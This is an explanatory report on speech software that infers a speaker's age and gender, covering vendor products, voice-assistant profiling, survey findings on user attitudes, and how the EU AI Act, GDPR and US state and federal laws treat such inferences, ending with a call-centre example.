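Some transcription services now include speaker profiling. Inworld's *Voice profiles*, a guide for developers, describes a service that returns the speaker's age group, gender, emotion, vocal style and accent along with the words. In the guide's example, someone asks about a delivery, and the service labels her young (0.78 confidence), female (0.91) and whispering (0.97).

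Inworld's profile is off unless the developer turns it on, and the speaker has no say in the setting. A developer who wants only to detect shouting also gets age and gender, because Inworld doesn't let developers switch off individual categories and tells them to discard what they don't want. The service is more careful than most research datasets in that it can answer "unclear" for both age and gender.

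Another company, Smallest.ai, removed age detection from its *Pulse STT* service in May 2026 but kept gender detection. Early in 2026 its guide *Age & gender detection* had suggested storing both labels next to each transcript for "demographic analytics or routing logic". The age groups were infant, teenager, adult and old, which left no sensible category for a seven-year-old. The company gave no reason for the change. Poor accuracy alone could explain it, but legal worries or a lack of customers could explain it equally well.

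### Voice assistants and advertising

Some voice assistants profile users based on what they ask for. *Echoes of Privacy* (2024) tested three assistants with 24,530 spoken queries from invented users over 20 months. Google attached demographic labels to the users and kept refining them, though less accurately than for people browsing the web. Amazon's Alexa assigned interests, mostly from shopping commands. The researchers found no such labels for Apple's Siri, although Apple's privacy policy allows profiling. The study does not show that any company estimated age or gender from the voice itself.

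Amazon's Echo is the clearest case of profiling without proper notice. Iqbal et al. (2023) report that Amazon used data from people's interactions with the speakers to target advertisements. It did not use the voice recordings directly, though it had patented a way to do so. Amazon added this use of the data to its public explanations only after the researchers released a draft of their paper, according to WashU's *Your smart speaker data is used in ways*. If customers didn't know they were being profiled from their shopping requests, they would be even less likely to notice profiling from the pitch of their voices.

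In February 2018, Spotify applied for a patent, later granted, on a system that would recommend music partly by a user's age, gender, emotional state and accent, as inferred from the voice, and by surroundings such as a train or a party. Biometric Update's *Spotify patent hints at speech recognition for music recommendations* notes that Spotify already lets users enter their gender and date of birth when they sign up. After the digital-rights group Access Now objected, Spotify replied in April 2021 that it had never used the technology and had no plans to (Access Now, 2021). Access Now wanted a public promise never to use, license or sell it.

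### Harms and benefits for the speaker

Companies could use a caller's voice to set prices or to make hiring and insurance decisions, though no such case has been documented. A company could quote more to callers who sound old, and they would have nothing to compare the quote with. Employers and insurers often have a date of birth already, so the voice would reveal most when an applicant has deliberately left it out, as in a phone interview after an anonymous application. Tom Bäckström, a speech researcher at Aalto University in Finland, warns in Nautilus' *Your Voice Gives Away Valuable Personal Information* that recordings could one day be used against the speaker.

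Vendors promise that estimating age from the voice will protect old people from fraud, but the same software could help fraudsters. TechTarget reported that one Nuance client, which managed retirement funds, attributed 30% to 40% of the fraud against its customers to their children and grandchildren. Relatives often know the passwords, so Nuance offered to alert the agent when the caller sounded too young for the account. That should catch many grandsons, but probably not a 66-year-old daughter, and it would also flag young relatives who are honestly helping. Hypothetically, a fraudster with a few thousand recorded calls could use age estimation to pick out the oldest-sounding people and call only them. The estimates wouldn't need to be very accurate, because a fraudster loses little by calling a few wrong people.

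Misgendering can cause practical problems as well as offence. An analyst told TechTarget that impostors are sometimes not even of the same gender as the name on the account. A security system that checked for this mismatch would also flag a trans woman whose voice the software labels male, and she might have to prove her identity every time she phoned her bank. Llimona and colleagues replaced the recorded gender with the detected one for every call they analysed, which would overwrite what such a customer had told the company. In a letter to Spotify's investors, Access Now argued that gender cannot be inferred without discriminating against trans and non-binary people. Vendors mostly claim personalisation as the benefit. Fonvirtual's *Real-time gender ID in calls*, for instance, advertises gender detection as a new level of personalisation.

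Detecting children can help a company comply with the law. Beranek told TechTarget that many countries restrict conversations with children, for example by making it illegal to record them, and that clients used the child detector for this reason. A child mistaken for an adult loses that protection, and the tests by Stewart and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models would often make this mistake. Storing a correct guess also carries a risk, because a database with "kid" next to some of the accounts would be useful to anyone looking for children.

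### What people say they would do

Alongside their experiments, Holtermann and colleagues asked 1,000 people in the United States whether they would stop using voice input if they learned that a chatbot inferred traits such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its answers. The five options ranged from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", and 43.6% of respondents said they would avoid such systems.

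Strong concern was about five times as common among people who had never used a chatbot (42.8%) as among daily users (8.3%), 32.7% of whom would carry on regardless. Among otherwise similar people, women were more worried than men, and people under 60 were more worried than older people. If half the women gave an answer at least as hesitant as "not sure", about 39% of the men would, and if half the older people did, 58% of those under 60 would.

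Most respondents (91%) could also name an advantage of voice, most often that speaking is faster than typing, and about a third (34%) would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. Holtermann and colleagues fear a vicious circle in which the people least worried about profiling adopt voice systems first and shape them through their feedback, while others, especially women, stay away.

The evidence for that last part is weak. Of about 400 infrequent users, 93 were willing to take up voice, and 29 of those were also worried about inference. Based on the published ratios, those 29 were about 16 of 43 women and 13 of 50 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

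People who have never used a chatbot also lose nothing by saying they would avoid its voice feature, and some of the 42.8% may simply not want a chatbot. The sample was not typical of the country either, because the researchers recruited it through a website that pays people to take part in studies and made sure that half the participants were over 60.

*Alexa, How Do You Protect My Privacy?* (2024), a survey of 1,103 people in Germany, also summarises several earlier surveys of what people know about voice data and privacy. One, of 683 people in the UK, found low awareness of the issues, with differences by age and profession. Another, of 116 people in the United States, found that many didn't realise their smart speakers kept recordings. People who don't know that a company stores the recording are unlikely to have considered what software could infer from it.

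Stated intentions are therefore best read as a first reaction to unfamiliar news. They are more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how many people would leave, since people can easily say they would stop using something convenient and then keep using it. A company could measure the actual effect by showing a clear notice to a random half of its users and counting how many switch off the microphone. Without a notice, even the 43.6% who object would probably keep using it.

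## What the law says about inferring age and gender from a voice

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required companies in the European Union to tell people when software is used to sort them by age or gender from their voices. The Act otherwise regulates such guesses little, and the EU's data protection law regulates them more. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and in Illinois they depend on how a court interprets the word "voiceprint".

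### Biometric categorisation in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. *Recital 16*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, lists sex and age among the possible categories. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count voice as a behavioural characteristic. A stored but unanalysed recording would not qualify as biometric data, but an embedding computed from it to estimate the speaker's age would.

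The definition excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of an online shop that analyses customers' bodies so they can preview a product on themselves. A call centre could hardly rely on this exception, because a phone line works without guessing the caller's age.

How strictly the Act treats a system depends on the trait it infers.

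| Inferred from the voice | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life, sexual orientation | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Emotions, at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Emotions, elsewhere | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Ethnic origin, health, genetic data | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
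| Age, gender | Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |

Age and gender are not among the traits that Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems from inferring about individuals from biometric data. The list does include religion, so a company could not lawfully sell a program that identified individual Muslims by their accents, as the Knesset classifiers partly managed to do. According to Recital 30, the ban does not stop researchers from lawfully labelling a dataset.

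High-risk systems are legal under the EU AI Act, but their makers have to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics. Lawyers ordinarily count age and sex as protected characteristics, since EU law forbids employers to discriminate on either ground. But Recital 54 ties the phrase to a list in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, that includes neither age nor sex.

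The Commission's draft guidelines follow the recital. Their examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that infers customers' gender from their typing to personalise advertising, and one that estimates age to keep minors off gambling sites. Neither example uses the voice, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the source of the data. I find this reading plausible but open to challenge, because recitals don't bind courts and the word "protected" adds nothing if it means the same as "sensitive". The guidelines are also still a draft, on which companies could comment until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*.

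Because an age check is not high-risk, the Act does not require its maker to reach any particular level of accuracy, even if the check wrongly shuts out adults or lets in children.

A system that uses a guess about age or gender can still be high-risk because of its purpose. In an example from the Commission's draft, cameras that infer travellers' age and gender at a border are not high-risk unless the authorities use the results to assess the risk each traveller poses. The Act's high-risk list also includes software that ranks job applicants and software that classifies emergency calls. The emergency-call category would probably cover a system that used callers' apparent age to decide whom to help first.

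A voice product that infers several traits can fall under several rules at once. Inworld's voice profile, for example, returns age, gender and emotion. Inferring age and gender carries only a duty to inform, but the Commission's draft treats call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices as high-risk, whether or not it identifies anyone. Detecting a whisper is not emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer an emotion such as fear.

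### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk uses on the Act's list were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week beforehand, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A speech clock sold to hospitals to detect dementia might belong to the later group.

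The delay also matters for systems already in use, because the high-risk rules apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the new date only once its design changes significantly. A program that infers callers' health, launched in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned, could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

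The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people about biometric categorisation.

### The duty to inform

Article 50(3) of the Act places this duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty also covers analysis after the event, so a company that runs an age classifier over last month's calls has to tell those callers too. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says people must be informed no later than their first exposure to the system, and includes a system that groups visitors by age among its examples. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

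According to the Commission, deployers have to disclose that the system is operating, but not why. A notice such as "This call uses biometric categorisation" might therefore satisfy Article 50(3), although few callers would understand from it that software was estimating their age.

The duty to tell people doesn't apply where the law permits biometric categorisation to detect or investigate crime, which would cover much police work on intercepted calls. The Act also doesn't apply to personal use, so someone who uploads a neighbour's voicemail to a chatbot and asks how old she sounds is not a deployer and doesn't have to tell her.

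### When the GDPR treats a voice as biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Data about a person's body or behaviour is biometric only if the processing allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The strictest rules, in Article 9, apply to biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone. An embedding that a bank uses to check that a caller is the account holder falls under Article 9, and the bank will usually need the customer's explicit consent. An embedding used only to estimate age normally doesn't, though it is biometric data under the AI Act.

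The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a recording linked to a phone number or an account qualifies. So does the label "female, about 60" attached to that recording, even if the label is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts.

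The company therefore needs a legal basis for the guess. If it doesn't ask for consent, it will probably claim a legitimate interest, which requires that the processing be necessary and that the person's own interests don't outweigh the company's. *Mousse*, a judgment of January 2025, shows how hard it can be to prove necessity. The French railway's ticket seller made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them properly. The Court held that a company doesn't need to know a customer's gender to sell a train ticket, since it can use a neutral greeting. A company that guesses gender from the voice in order to say "madam" would have an even weaker case, because the customer never stated a gender.

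The GDPR also gives speakers rights that the AI Act doesn't:

- The company must tell them what it uses their data for and on what legal basis, which fills the gap that Article 50(3) leaves.
- They can ask for a copy of the data, including the estimated age or gender.
- They can object. If the company relies on a legitimate interest, it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it uses the guess for direct marketing, it must stop without exception.
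- They can have inaccurate data corrected.

In *Deldits*, decided in March 2025, the Court ruled that Hungary could not demand proof of surgery before correcting a trans man's gender in its asylum register. A trans woman could rely on the same right to correction if her bank had replaced her recorded gender with a classifier's output. A company might reply that its field records only how the voice sounds, in which case "male" could be accurate, but it would then have no good reason to use the field for anything else.

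Hungary's data protection authority has applied these rules to voice analysis. In 2022 it fined a bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for using software on recorded customer calls to detect emotions and decide whom to call back. The bank had not properly told customers about the analysis or given them a way to object. The case concerned emotions, but a company could just as easily make both mistakes when inferring age.

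### What counts as a voiceprint in Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. He et al. argue for sending models only the words, partly because of the legal risks of sending the sound, and point to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which leads to hundreds of lawsuits a year. Before collecting a person's voiceprint, a company must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In 2024 the state limited damages to one payment per person, however many times a company collected the same data in the same way, and allowed releases to be signed electronically.

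The law lists "voiceprint" among biometric identifiers without defining it. Courts agree that a plain recording isn't a voiceprint, but disagree about whether analyzing a voice without identifying anyone creates one.

Plaintiffs can argue that the statute covers voiceprints even when they aren't used to identify anyone. Only its definition of "biometric information" mentions use to identify an individual, and the legislature could have put the same condition in its definition of "biometric identifier" if it had wanted it to apply to voiceprints. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer objected to an automated drive-through that, according to his complaint, measured the pitch, volume and duration of his speech and worked out his age, gender, accent and nationality. A federal judge in Illinois let the case go ahead because software that measured his voice in this way could plausibly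 have collected a voiceprint.

Companies answer that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, as the word implies. A federal appeals court in California accepted this argument for faces in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Facebook had computed numerical "face signatures" for people without accounts who appeared in uploaded photographs, but it could not use the signatures to identify them. The court therefore held that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover the signatures. Its reading of that law does not bind Illinois courts.

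A suit filed in Illinois in December 2025 against Fireflies.AI, which transcribes online meetings, raises the question less directly because it concerns recognising speakers, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a voiceprint. The plaintiff alleges that the software recognises people by their voices, including people who never signed up for it.

For age estimation, much would depend on what the company computes to produce the estimate. An estimated age of 62 can't identify anyone, but programs often derive the estimate from a speaker embedding, which can also be used to recognise a person. Even under the narrower test, that embedding could count as a voiceprint if the company was able to match it to a name. A program that measured only average pitch and speaking rate would carry much less legal risk, though it would also be less accurate.

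### Children's voices and inferred traits elsewhere in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to others that know they are collecting a particular child's data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information, so a service normally needs a parent's consent to collect one. The service doesn't need consent for a recording that replaces typed words, such as a spoken search, if it uses the recording only to answer the request and deletes it immediately. Running an age or gender classifier on the recording for advertising would go beyond that purpose.

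When the FTC updated its rules in 2025, it added voiceprints and other biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise an individual. It had also proposed covering any data derived from a child's voice, which would have included an estimated age, but dropped this from the final text. The resulting distinction, between data that can identify a person and other data derived from the voice, is similar to the one companies want courts to draw in Illinois.

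California's consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see inferences a business generated itself, so a Californian could in principle find out what age a company had guessed from her voice. Colorado's rules give extra protection to inferences about traits such as race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to those about age or gender alone. Oregon's law treats information that someone is transgender or non-binary as sensitive. A phone company there could unintentionally hold sensitive data if it recorded that a customer's voice suggested a different gender from the one on the account.

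Other laws govern how a company uses the guess. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by sex, and He and colleagues warn that a model could discriminate this way by picking up the speaker's sex from the audio, even if no one asked it to identify it. A separate federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. To use these laws, applicants would still have to find out that their voices affected the decision.

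### Laws that call for age checks

Other laws push companies towards estimating age. The UK's Online Safety Act requires sites that carry pornography and some other harmful content to use "highly effective" checks on whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the regulator, judges methods on accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Its list of methods that could qualify includes estimating age from a face but not from a voice. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act lets businesses either estimate users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. A federal judge blocked that law in March 2025, and the state appealed.

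These laws conflict with privacy because a service can't identify the children without also checking the adults. If a site has a million users and 30,000 of them are under 18, it has to estimate the ages of 970,000 adults to find the children. To do this by voice, it has to collect a recording from each adult, and the doubtful cases, mostly young adults, will also have to show an identity document.

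The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. Biometric Update's *EU moves forward on age verification with release of guidelines, software* reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on that duty are voluntary and warn platforms not to restrict children's rights unduly. In the United States, a service that collects personal information without parental consent to check a user's age could break the children's privacy law. The FTC announced in February 2026 that it would not act against services that do this solely to check age, provided that they delete the information promptly and use it for nothing else.

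A service can avoid collecting the data by treating every user as a child, which suits a homework helper better than a betting site. Another option is to estimate age on the user's own device, as the Helix check does. This is the better compromise where a check is unavoidable, and it may also reduce the legal risk. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprint and face data stored on its customers' phones. Estimating age on the device doesn't prevent wrong estimates, and users have to trust that the software deletes the audio.

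### A call centre that routes callers by apparent age

A travel company with customers in Germany and Illinois might use software that estimates each caller's age from the first three seconds of the call, moves anyone who sounds 65 or older to the front of the queue, and saves the estimate with the call record.

In Germany, the AI Act would treat inferring callers' age and gender from their voices as biometric categorisation. This is not banned and, on the Commission's reading, not high-risk. A company that uses such software has to tell callers about it before they speak, because the software starts with their first words. If the software also reported which callers sounded angry, the system would become high-risk from December 2027.

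The GDPR also requires the message, or a privacy notice it points to, to give the purpose and the legal basis. The company would probably rely on its legitimate interest in serving older people quickly, and would then have to explain why it couldn't use the date of birth on the booking or ask callers their age. Telefónica argued that younger people lied about their age, which is a fair argument but a weaker one for a company that already has most customers' birth dates. Callers also need a practical way to object, such as pressing a key before the analysis begins. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions with serious effects probably don't apply to a place in a queue, though they might if the callers were stranded abroad and needed urgent help.

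Routing by apparent gender would be harder to defend than routing by apparent age. EU law forbids sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services, but it forbids age discrimination only in employment.

In Illinois, the company's obligations depend on whether a court decides that the software collects voiceprints. If the court followed the reasoning in *Zellmer* and the software kept nothing that could identify a caller, the company would have no obligations to callers under the biometric law. If it followed *Carpenter*, the company would need to give each caller written notice and get a signed release before the first three seconds were over. A spoken "yes" might count as an electronic signature, but a recorded announcement is not written notice. With 100,000 callers from Illinois, damages could reach $100 million for negligence and $500 million for recklessness.

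The company could cut the risk in both places by analysing the voices only of callers who say they are over 65 and agree to the check. Anyone who declined could give a booking number instead. If 15,000 of the 100,000 callers took the voice check, the most the company could owe in Illinois for negligence would fall to $15 million.
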